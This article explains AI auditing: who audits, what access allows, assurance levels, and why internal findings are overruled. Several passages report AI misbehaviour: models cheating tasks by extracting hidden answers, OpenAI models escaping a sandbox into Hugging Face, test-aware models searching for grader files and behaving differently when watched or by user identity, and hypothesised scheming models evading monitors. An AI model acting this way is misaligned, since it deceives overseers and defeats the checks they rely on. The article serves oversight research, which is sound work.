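# Internal and External AI Auditors: Access, Retaliation, Conflicts of Interest and Legal Protection

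## Who audits AI systems and how an audit works

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the company that builds it, against stated claims or standards, and it ends in a reported finding. Internal auditors work for the company whose system they check, while external auditors come from testing firms, nonprofits, universities, newsrooms and government agencies. AI auditing takes much of its vocabulary from financial auditing but has few of its rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers who let outsiders see non-public information mostly do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Much of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

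Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot. When users ask whether two common medicines are safe to take together, it nearly always answers well, but in about one in 2,000 of these conversations it recommends a dose that could kill.

An employee on the company's safety team finds the fault first. She can search the logs of the trial release, where a million such conversations would contain around 500 bad answers, look through the training data, and talk to the people who built the model. Within a week she knows that the failure is real and roughly why it happens. She writes it up for her manager, but someone else decides when to launch. If the company ships anyway, she can argue, resign, or break confidentiality and face the consequences.

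Suppose instead that the company hires an outside testing firm. The firm gets three weeks with a near-final version of the system and a contract that lists what to test. If the list omits medicine, the firm may never ask medical questions. If the list includes medicine, and the firm sends 500 questions of a kind the system answers badly once in 2,000 times, it still has about a 78 per cent chance of seeing no bad answer (0.9995 to the power of 500). Even if it sees one, it can't tell a fluke from a pattern without user logs. The company also reads the draft report before anyone else does, and the firm has a conflict of interest because it would like another contract next year.

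A university researcher with an ordinary account can test a model only after its release. Over 5,000 questions, she would expect two or three bad answers. She can't tell what caused them or whether the company found the fault months ago. But she doesn't need anyone's approval to publish her paper, and she can post the transcripts the same day. The company can reply that her prompts were unrealistic, and it can close her account.

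### First, second and third parties

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the traditional way of classifying audits by the auditor's distance from the company. In a first-party audit, a company checks its own products. In a second-party audit, a contractual counterparty checks them or hires someone else to do it. For example, a city that buys facial recognition software might want to test it for bias. In a third-party audit, someone engages an ostensibly independent body to check the products.

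Writers on AI have not kept to this usage. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls a consultancy under contract to the developer a second party and reserves "third party" for outsiders without a contract. In *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), an independent consultancy is a third party, and another team in the same company can be a second party. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) and Farley and Lansang's law journal article *AI Auditing* (2025) use "external" for outsiders the company hires and "third-party" for those it doesn't. *AI auditing* (2024) calls anyone with a contract "internal", including the "independent auditors" of the European Union's Digital Services Act.

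The term "external auditor" doesn't specify whether the company hired the auditor, so this section uses more specific terms. An *internal auditor* is an employee who checks the employer's own AI systems or safety practices, whatever their job title. A *contracted evaluator* is an outside organisation that tests a system by agreement with its developer, paid or unpaid. An *independent researcher* is an outsider who tests a system without such an agreement.

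| Source | Internal auditor | Contracted evaluator | Independent researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raji and colleagues | first party | usually third party | not conventionally an auditor |
| *Addressing the regulatory gap* | first party | second party | third party |
| *Pragmatic auditing* | first or second party | third party | "black box" auditor |
| *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* | internal | external | third party |
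| Farley and Lansang | internal | external | third party |
| *AI auditing* | internal | internal | external |

The contracted evaluators in the middle column range from a firm that spends three weeks sending questions to a model to an embedded evaluator who works inside the company with access close to an employee's. For this reason, Bogen (2025) treats independence as a spectrum in *Assessing AI*, a study for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights nonprofit. She asks who controls which systems the auditor may examine and what the auditor may ask, who decides what to disclose, and whether the auditor wants a long relationship with the company. Readers can learn more about an audit from the answers than from whether it is classed as first-, second- or third-party.

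*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* counts government inspectors as third-party auditors because the company doesn't hire them. They still belong in a separate category, because the law can require the company to give them access, which a university researcher can't count on. In the United States, nursing home inspectors read clinical records and interview people on site, and a regulator, not the home, selects and pays them. Frontier AI has no close American equivalent. After a 2026 breach involving OpenAI at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the news site Common Dreams quoted two experts who found that "no government agency has both the mandate and expertise" to investigate. As far as the two knew, the outsiders who had examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. A public body that sees only what a developer agrees to show it is, in practice, in the same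 position as a contracted evaluator.

### Audit, evaluation and red teaming

Bogen complains that people use these words interchangeably, and they still do. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), for example, uses "third-party assessment" to cover the work of outsiders who "assess, evaluate, audit, or verify". The differences matter because each activity supports a different conclusion.

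Red teaming is adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system fail. A red team that gets a chatbot to recommend a lethal dose has shown that the failure can happen, but little about how often it does. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. A finding that the chatbot recommends a lethal dose one time in 2,000 is therefore an evaluation result. An audit compares such a result with a standard. If the company has promised that its model will not recommend dangerous doses, an auditor can check the figure and the company's records against that promise and conclude that the company has not kept it.

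Some definitions of an audit are narrower. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) uses the word only when the auditor has formal access and reaches a determinate outcome, such as pass or fail. That seems too strict because it would exclude the university researcher. She can check a system against a public promise using only an ordinary account, though her evidence will be more limited.

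The best-known case of confusion over the word "auditor" involves METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Its staff tested early versions of GPT-4 for OpenAI, and outsiders began to call it an auditor. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a statement published by May 2024, METR said that it "has not intended to claim to have audited anything". It explained that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and that nobody had formally committed to considering the results when deciding whether to release the model. METR also considered its access too limited, because the testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on chosen tasks) and never had the version that OpenAI released.

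By autumn 2026, METR was doing several of these jobs at once. In September it published a pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In October it reported on a red-teaming exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. In October and November it reviewed sections of Anthropic's risk report. This review came closest to an audit, because the reviewers weighed the company's stated conclusions against evidence. In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck calls work like the pre-release evaluation "fact generation" and work like the risk report review "evidence analysis". He finds it odd that proposals such as *Frontier AI Auditing* combine the two, since the skills they require may have little in common.

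Companies also bring in outsiders to help with testing rather than to check anyone's work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, lists "supplementation" among the uses of outside assessors, who can add specialist knowledge or extra staff when testing is busiest.

### The five steps, and who holds power at each

An audit of an AI system follows the same steps as any other audit. Someone chooses the auditor, someone grants access, the auditor tests the system and reports the results, and someone may or may not act on the report.

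The company under audit usually chooses its auditor. Raji and colleagues surveyed thirteen audit schemes, most of them from other industries. In nine, the audited party selected and paid the auditor, and in four a regulator did. Internal auditors work for the company, but a good reporting line can give them some independence from the managers whose work they examine. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), internal audit reports its findings to the governing body. A company can also decide not to hire an auditor. Cathy O'Neil, who founded the auditing firm ORCAA, has said that she most often loses a job because a client's lawyers fear that an audit might find a problem the client can't fix and so deprive it of "plausible deniability". Farley and Lansang quote the remark as a sign that hired auditors, too, can serve a client's wish not to know about problems. Independent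 researchers choose what to audit and don't need the company to invite them.

The company has the most control at the second step. An internal auditor can ask a colleague for a file. A contracted evaluator gets the access the contract provides, which can be extensive. METR (2026) reported that for an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers. Even so, METR wrote that a traditional pre-release evaluation could not establish whether models were merely learning to evade OpenAI's monitoring, because that requires deep access to internal systems. An independent researcher has black-box access, meaning they can only send inputs and read outputs, through an account that the company can close. All thirteen schemes in the survey gave auditors some route to confidential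 material, and Raji and colleagues saw a sharp contrast with outside scrutiny of AI.

Auditors have the most control during testing, and their choices there can affect the result more than anything else. METR estimated the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured in the hours a human would need. The model cheated often, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR published both numbers and explained why it trusted neither. A less scrupulous tester could have published only one, and a company with a say over the method would clearly have preferred one over the other. Companies sometimes do have that say. Outside auditors of Pymetrics' hiring software used what they called a "cooperative audit", in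 which the company helped to frame the questions. Raji and colleagues judged that this compromised the auditors' independence.

Companies seldom release internal audit reports, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) gives this as one reason why outsiders don't find internal audits credible. Contracted evaluators often work under a redaction right, a developer's contractual power to remove material before publication. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions as a result of the review. It still warned readers that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight". The warning seems right, because the findings were too mild to test whether OpenAI would keep to the understanding.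 Independent researchers publish what they like and carry the legal and professional risk themselves.

After an audit, the company mostly decides what to do about the findings, whoever wrote the report. Only an inspector with legal powers can make it act. Companies do sometimes act on what reviewers find. In 2015 an internal review at Amazon stopped the deployment of a résumé-screening system that discriminated against women. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes found safety problems in frontier models before release, and that the developers then fixed them. Outsiders without a contract have to rely on public embarrassment, customers and the courts, which sometimes works. Gender Shades, an outside study of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, compared error rates across gender and skin tone, and its researchers credit it with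 pushing three major providers to narrow the gaps substantially.

Raji and colleagues observe that a third-party audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from one the company runs on itself when the company selects and pays the auditor, sets the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and faces little obligation afterwards.

### The trade-off

A testable hypothesis is that auditors closer to a company can see more but speak less freely. Brundage and colleagues write that company statements draw on insider access but lack credibility, while outside assessors may be free of conflicts of interest but often lack the access to judge risk. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) places hired auditors in between.

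To test the claim, one must record what each auditor could examine and whether it could publish an unwelcome finding without the company's permission and still keep its job, contract or account. The claim fails if auditors with deep access can regularly do so, or if outsiders with almost no access are just as constrained, for example by lawsuits.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is an awkward case for the simple claim that auditors' access and editorial independence don't increase together. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information, and they had no right to approve the public report. METR says this gave it more direct access and more editorial independence than earlier engagements had. But any of the four companies could have left the project silently before approving the release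 of its information, and each could redact what it had shared. METR also admitted that the need to preserve good working relationships had affected its judgment calls. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

Two mechanisms could be at work here, and they call for different remedies. The first is secrecy. A company that shows an auditor its unreleased models has a fair reason to keep the details private, and a contract can in principle protect those details while leaving the auditor free to publish the conclusion. Buck calls this arrangement "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as an insult. Its weakness is that readers must take the auditor's word. The second mechanism is dependence. An auditor who needs the company's goodwill, for a salary or for next year's access, may soften a finding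 that no contract forbids. Better-written contracts won't fix that without changes to who pays, who chooses the auditor and who can refuse an audit, perhaps through laws that make audits mandatory. The following sections examine whether the trade-off is fixed or depends on contracts and law.

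## What each auditor can see and what it can conclude

An auditor's access limits what it can conclude. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts that access into levels. The lowest is black-box access, which is limited to inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access opens the whole model: its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its activations (the values it computes while working on an input) and the ability to train it further. The paper uses "outside-the-box" for contextual access, which covers what surrounds the model, such as training data, code and the company's own test results. Contextual access doesn't come automatically with the weights, so an auditor that has them may still not know how the company trained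 the model. An auditor may also have only contextual access, for example if it can read a company's incident reports but can't use the model.

### Black-box access

At the start of 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading proprietary model that had gone beyond black-box access, apart from some summary documents. Black-box auditors can run sets of test questions, write hostile prompts by hand, use a program to search for bad outputs by trial and error, and try attacks that worked on other models.

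*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* stresses the strengths of these tests: they examine the system itself, work the same way on any model, and are easy to repeat. A single bad output can refute a company's claim that its system never produces such outputs, but showing that a failure is rare is much harder.

If each query has probability *p* of triggering a failure, an auditor who sends *n* queries will see at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses, 1,000 queries give the auditor about a 9.5 per cent chance of seeing it. A 95 per cent chance takes about 30,000 queries.

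An auditor who has seen no failures in 1,000 queries can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below about 0.3 per cent, since at any higher rate there was at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. If the true rate is 0.01 per cent, ten million uses would produce about 1,000 failures, but the auditor could not rule out 30,000.

An employee who can search ten million logged uses should expect them to include about 1,000 cases, give or take about 60, but she still has to recognise them. A filter that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 would mix the real cases with about 10,000 false alarms. She can sort through the flagged conversations, though it is tedious, while the outsider has none to review.

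The outsider's figures assume that the queries are independent and representative. Rewording one question a thousand times doesn't produce a thousand independent trials. Unrepresentative queries are an even bigger problem. If all the failures fall in the 1 per cent of conversations that concern medicine, and one in 100 of those conversations fails, an auditor who knows this needs only about 300 medical questions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. An auditor who never asks about medicine could send a million queries and see none. Red teams choose unrepresentative inputs on purpose, so the failures they find can't be used to estimate the failure rate.

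Black-box access also hides which part of a system produced an answer. If a chatbot declines to explain how to make a poison, the model may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked its reply. The difference matters if someone finds a way round the filter. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model why it gave an answer doesn't help much, because its explanation often doesn't match what produced it.

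### Partial access

An auditor's access can fall anywhere between an ordinary account and the full weights. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, included access to a "railfree" model and raw chain of thought. Each additional kind of access lets the auditor check another kind of claim. A version without filters shows what the model could do if the filters failed. Earlier versions show whether a behaviour appeared or faded during training. Word probabilities show an attacker when a new phrasing has made a harmful reply slightly more likely, even if the model still refuses, so she can build on that phrasing.

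Access labels are not used consistently. Brundage and colleagues describe the lowest level of their scale as black-box access but include chains of thought and word probabilities in it, while Casper and colleagues would call word probabilities grey-box. The list of what an auditor received is therefore a better guide than the label to what the audit could have found.

### White-box access

An auditor with the weights can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, and use this to search directly for inputs that make the system fail. This works well for images, whose pixels can change by tiny amounts. Text is harder because words can't be changed gradually, so researchers use approximations or disturb the model's internal representations instead. Casper and colleagues report that such searches find prompts that look like gibberish, which a human tester would almost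 never think of.

Black-box auditors can gain some of this power by running white-box searches for attacks on openly available models, then trying the resulting prompts on the closed model. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way. The method works only if the two models share a weakness, and the auditor learns little if the attack fails.

Fine-tuning lets an auditor test whether a model is unable to do something dangerous or just refuses to, which look the same from outside. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the ability often survives. In several experiments that Casper and colleagues cite, further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety training. An auditor who tries this learns what a thief could do with stolen weights, or a customer could do if the company sells a fine-tuning service.

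Auditors can also look for evidence inside the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor might want to know whether a chatbot answers conservatives and liberals differently. With black-box access, she can only compare examples. With white-box access, she can train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, she has better evidence that the model won't adapt its answers to the user's politics. In *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, Abdelnabi and Salem applied a related method to models' awareness of being tested. They located activations linked to that awareness, then pushed models towards or away from it and observed the effect on their behaviour.

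A classifier may fail because the information is absent or because the classifier is too simple to find it. In 2024, Casper and colleagues still considered thorough analysis of large models an open problem. White-box access can provide some evidence that a fault is absent, which no finite number of black-box queries can do without further assumptions. But it can't show what the company trained the model on, whether customers get the same weights, or whether its staff followed its safety rules.

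### Documents, logs and people

An auditor needs contextual access to check claims about the company. If a developer promises to test every model for biological risks before release, the auditor has to see the test records and the dates. Examining training data can reveal faults that no one thought to test for. Researchers who examined widely used datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. The company's own test results help an outsider choose what to test, which in the medical example cut the number of queries from 30,000 to 300. Settings files save time, since a developer may have spent weeks or months finding the right settings for fine-tuning. Outsiders seldom get any of this without the company's consent, although European Union platform law gives some researchers a right to data.

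An auditor with full access to a company's records may still be unable to tell why the company chose a dataset or who overruled a warning if nobody wrote it down. *Can AI be Auditable?* describes developers who work on several projects at once and treat documentation as optional, and companies whose systems don't log enough for an auditor to reconstruct what happened.

This supports a point that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, made to Scientific American in September 2026. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports his view that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," Chiodo said. He exaggerates, because software can search a million documents. But no search will find a decision that two managers made without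 writing it down, and an engineer can often say in five minutes which files matter. Chiodo also wants the audit team to mirror the development team, because he thinks nobody can audit a role they don't understand.

Internal auditors have a large advantage here. Even the Frontier Model Forum, which favours outside assessments as a complement to internal ones, credits internal teams with deep knowledge of their systems. An outsider's interviews are also weaker evidence if the company picks the interviewees or a manager is in the room.

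### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues turned these differences into a scale of how far readers can trust an audit's conclusion. The level measures the auditor's confidence, not the company's safety, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that the safeguards are terrible. Brundage and colleagues gave the cost estimates in the table "with very high uncertainty".

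| AI Assurance Level | Typical access | Can detect | Would miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months with one system; several model versions; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; grey-box access; samples of logs and training data; staff interviews | Sloppy safety work; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
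| 3, high | Years; white-box access; any process or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring tools; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams; short-notice inspections; hardware checks | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that the system's designers had never imagined | Several million dollars a year |

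The biggest difference is between the second and third levels. A level 1 auditor relies mostly on what the company tells her. A level 2 auditor gathers direct evidence, for example by repeating a sample of the company's tests and checking that the audited model is the one customers use. But she still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving her. Audits at these two levels are therefore better at catching mistakes than fraud.

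In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier. They judged level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible at the time, and hoped that heavy investment might make both possible during 2027. The scale is a proposal, based partly on practice in finance and arms control. The entries under "can detect" are expert judgments, not results from trials in which auditors hunted for planted faults. Auditors who use the scale have to state what they took on trust. This matters because "We found no evidence of dangerous cyber capabilities" means much less after three weeks with an API (a programming interface for sending queries) than after a year inside the company.

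### Why testing the finished model misses some risks

Most outside tests have started near the end of training. In July 2026, during internal security tests, OpenAI models escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI attributed much of the activity to a research model that it used only internally. An evaluator waiting for the next public release would not have tested that model.

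Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, uses the incident in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) to argue against relying on tests of the final version. It points out that companies use their models internally long before release, and a badly behaved model could do harm during that time, for instance by launching unauthorised copies of itself or tampering with its successor's training. Many risks also depend as much on the company's controls as on the model. An evaluator with only the finished model can't know whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use, or what staff do when an alarm goes off.

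Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) warns about "scheming" models, which covertly pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Such a model would pass a final test only if it behaved well whenever it might get caught and testers couldn't follow its reasoning. An earlier version might be worse at hiding its goal, so an auditor who tests versions from several points in training could catch the goal while it is still visible. An auditor who inspects the training data could see whether the company had been accidentally rewarding it.

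Auditors also need a record of the developer's interventions in training, to judge whether a problem was more likely removed or hidden. Suppose engineers notice alarming passages in a model's chain of thought and add training examples with more innocent reasoning. Each correction may be sensible, but after enough rounds the engineers have in effect trained the model to write innocent-looking reasoning, whatever it goes on to do. The finished model would look harmless whether they had removed the problem or hidden it.

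Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make: training didn't reward the model for subverting its developers, strong tests found no tendency to do so, the model never tried to during internal use, and the company would notice if the model reasoned about doing so. Testing the finished model helps an auditor check mainly the second claim and, in part, the fourth. The auditor needs training records to check the first and internal logs to check the third.

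Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it plans to do such assessments itself. It also says it is "very uncertain" whether scheming is easier to spot during training. But the case for looking earlier doesn't depend on scheming. By OpenAI's account, the models in the Hugging Face incident were only trying to solve the tests it had set them.

### Models that recognise the tester

The query calculations assume that a model treats a test like any other conversation, but that assumption has been getting weaker. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that signs of test awareness rose from 1 or 2 per cent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 per cent in experimental models. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py". When researchers suppressed this awareness, covert misbehaviour increased, so a clean test result may partly reflect the model's belief that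 it was being tested.

A model's answers may also depend on who is asking. *User awareness in frontier models*, a study that Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published with the nonprofit AI lab Transluce in August 2026, tested Claude models with 280 user identities. The models saw these identities through Claude Code, a programming tool that shows the model the email address of the user's account. The identities fell into four groups of 70: well-known AI figures, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from outside AI, and ordinary Americans as a baseline. The models received the same items under every identity, about 100 for each task. They predicted whether they would stand by their choice in an ethical dilemma, estimated their chance of solving hard exam questions, graded other answers, and responded to requests that might or might not be harmful. The user's identity had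 no direct bearing on the right answers.

For the well-known AI figures, Claude's confidence that it would stand by its choices fell by 1.4 percentage points on average. Its estimated chance of solving the exam questions fell by 1.5 points, and its grades fell by 0.11 on a ten-point scale. It also reasoned before answering more often, by 4 points on the dilemmas. These average changes are tiny but statistically clear, and the effects for particular people were much larger. With Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, confidence fell by 5 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the ordinary range. Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious when they came from Askell, and 14 points more likely when they came from the linguist Emily Bender.

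Zhong and colleagues chose the Claude models and the tasks after these showed some of the clearest effects in a pilot, so the main figures may overstate the effects elsewhere. They then compared Askell with control identities on 24 models from six families. Her name lowered confidence in 22 of them, significantly in 16, and raised it significantly in none. A full repeat on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 showed similar group effects, but Askell ranked only 45th and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky ranked first.

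Reading the models' reasoning is becoming a poor way to catch this. The older GLM-4.6 mentioned who the user was in 64 per cent of its reasoning traces, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30 per cent. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3 per cent, although their behaviour still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63 per cent.

Shifts of this size wouldn't hide a chatbot that often recommends lethal doses, but outside tests now have to control for the tester's identity. A well-known safety researcher who logs in under her own name may see slightly different behaviour from what the public gets. The invented people with AI employers produced weaker shifts in the same direction, so the problem also affects contracted evaluators and company staff who use work addresses. An unknown university researcher with a personal account has an advantage here. Other auditors can easily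 repeat their tests under several ordinary identities and compare the results. That won't reveal behaviour that a model shows only to particular real people, and Zhong and colleagues worry that evaluations built on made-up names will miss it. They mostly measured answers to fixed prompts and have not shown that models sabotage important work for some users.

Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected in Krywko's article that random samples of real use don't let auditors anticipate new problems. He is right about failures that have not happened yet, which require deliberate tests, but real logs are better evidence of failures already happening.

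### Why developers limit access, and what might reassure them

Stolen weights would let a rival copy an expensive model or let criminals remove its safeguards. The law also limits access, because privacy rules protect users' conversations and export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain information. Brundage and colleagues add that an auditor who works for several competitors might carry secrets between them. Deep audits also take staff time, and a test just before release can delay a product.

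Some objections to giving auditors access are less convincing. While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google said that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated and note that developers have strong incentives to limit outsiders' access unless the law requires them to grant it.

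One proposed answer is a supervised interface, where the auditor writes a test that uses the model's internals, the developer runs it on its own computers, and the auditor gets back only the results. In one version, the auditor first develops the test on a mock model and mock data. The weights never leave the company, but a clever auditor could reconstruct them from some results, so someone has to settle disputes over particular requests. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine the threats to such remote evaluations in more detail.

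The other main answer to the security objection is to have auditors work in a secure room at the company's offices, on monitored machines. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors similarly visit nuclear sites, and "clean teams" examine confidential files before a merger. Casper and colleagues think such measures could reduce the risk of leaks to roughly the level that employees already pose, and note that rivals regularly try to hire those employees. The security objection is therefore a strong reason not to send an auditor a copy of the weights, but a much weaker reason to stop her from working on them under supervision.

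How well these arrangements protect a secret depends on its size. Apollo Research separates information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from information that fits in a sentence, such as an algorithmic trick. A company can protect the bulk material by limiting how much data leaves its machines. An auditor can simply remember a short secret, so to protect those the company has to rely on confidentiality agreements or start with an older training run whose secrets have lost much of their value.

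Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators may also need to hide their test questions from the developer, who could otherwise tune the model to pass. A secure environment therefore has to protect both sides' secrets. OpenMined, which builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on specially protected chips, but as of January 2026 it had done so only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

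An auditor that negotiates access may still get less than it needs. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed a four-month pilot, perhaps so much that Apollo could not reach a definite finding.

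## Why internal findings often fail to change company decisions

An internal auditor with good access can find out what is wrong, but someone else usually decides what to do about it. In the medicine example, several people could stop the safety employee's finding from changing anything. The product team may never have wanted anyone to check medical questions. Her manager may be responsible for the launch date, and the company's lawyers may not let her write plainly. Perhaps nobody who reads the report has the power to delay the release. The company can also dissolve her team before anyone fixes the fault.

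Most of the evidence about how internal findings affect company decisions comes from interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of what the industry calls "responsible AI", which includes work on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. In more than 120 of them, companies gave this work a lower priority than building and releasing products. Most of the studies rely on what staff told researchers, and only two ran controlled experiments. They show that the complaint is widespread but don't measure how often companies overrule a finding.

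### The 2020 audit procedure

Even a thorough internal audit leaves the main decisions to others. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, set out a procedure for auditing a product before launch. It is called SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. They illustrated it with two invented products, a smile-triggered photo booth and a tool that screens families for child abuse.

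1. **Scoping.** The auditors read the product team's requirements, ask what the system is for and whom it could harm, and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. They hardly touch the system itself.
2. **Mapping.** They list everyone involved, interview the engineers and start a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for listing and ranking the ways a product could fail. The photo booth, for instance, may not recognise the smiles of some autistic people.
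3. **Artifact collection.** They gather the documents that the developers should have written, including a description of the training data. For the booth, this shows that about 78 per cent of the people in the training photos are 45 or younger. If a document is missing, the auditors can sometimes make the product team write it, or they write it themselves.
4. **Testing.** They try to make the system fail, beginning with the highest-ranked risks, and rate each failure by likelihood and severity.
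5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's principles, agree on repairs with the engineers and write the final report. The booth might get more varied training photos and ask customers' permission before it uses the smile detector. The company might cancel the child abuse tool, because a mistake could break up a family or leave a child in danger.

Management chooses which systems to audit, a choice that Raji and colleagues call discretionary and leave outside their procedure. The auditors judge the product against principles the company wrote. They can measure how much worse a system works for one group than another, but the procedure doesn't specify how large a gap is acceptable. The audit report informs the release decision but doesn't determine it. An audit team could complete all five stages and measure how often a chatbot gives dangerous answers, and an executive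 could still decide that the rate was low enough.

Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company they check, and warn that audits can become "acts of reputation management". They add that in industries such as aviation and finance, internal audits are only one part of a larger system of checks.

### Where findings stop

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. They had contacted more than 150, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The interviewees mostly found product teams agreeable, but engineers said that although they wanted to help, they had no time because the launch was close. Ethics staff did best when they joined at the design stage, but teams often consulted them only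 after training the model, when a serious finding meant rushed work or a delay.

One director outside the ethics teams told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team. Academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The director said that a small team couldn't audit every product and that each product team had its own launch reviews. His point about the team's size is reasonable, but his system lets the people who want to launch a product decide whether anyone needs to check it.

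Product managers control much of the time and money, so ethics staff depend on them. But these managers may not think it is their job to stop a launch. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, a 2025 study of product managers who work with generative AI, found that they described themselves as "guardrails" rather than "gatekeepers". When several teams shared responsibility and the policies were unclear, often nobody acted.

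Companies also judge product teams by figures such as revenue and monthly users. A former intern at a company that depended on user engagement told Ali and colleagues that his team could win an argument for slowing the spread of harmful material only by showing that the company would lose more money by doing nothing. He couldn't recall anyone proving this. This standard favours launching, because an auditor can seldom estimate the financial cost of harm that hasn't happened yet.

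Ethics staff had little formal authority and relied on engineers who knew and trusted them, so they could lose their allies in each reorganisation. One intern had three bosses in three months.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, found similar problems in 26 interviews at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven of the 26 interviewees did responsible AI work as volunteers, on top of their official jobs. Their organisations most often acted only when journalists, regulators or other outsiders pushed them. Some staff made use of this by asking in meetings what would happen if the investigative newsroom ProPublica found out. One data scientist saw ethical problems but said more senior people made the decisions. At a later workshop, several discussion groups recommended giving people at many levels of a company a veto that nobody could overrule for other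 reasons.

Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80 per cent of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. The figure doesn't show what share of recommendations went unimplemented, because an auditor whose clients followed 49 suggestions and ignored one would be among the 80 per cent.

Companies have become better organised since the earliest studies. Deng and colleagues describe a shift from improvised fairness tests to dedicated roles and established procedures, and some employees' performance targets now include documentation. But studies from 2024 and 2025 still report too little time, money and staff, and leaders often resist work that would delay a launch.

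Better procedures don't help much if product teams see no reason to use them. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes a study that was meant to improve one organisation's templates, checklists and audit processes. After sitting in on eleven governance and project meetings in 2023, the researchers concluded that practitioners' resistance to using such tools at all was the more urgent problem.

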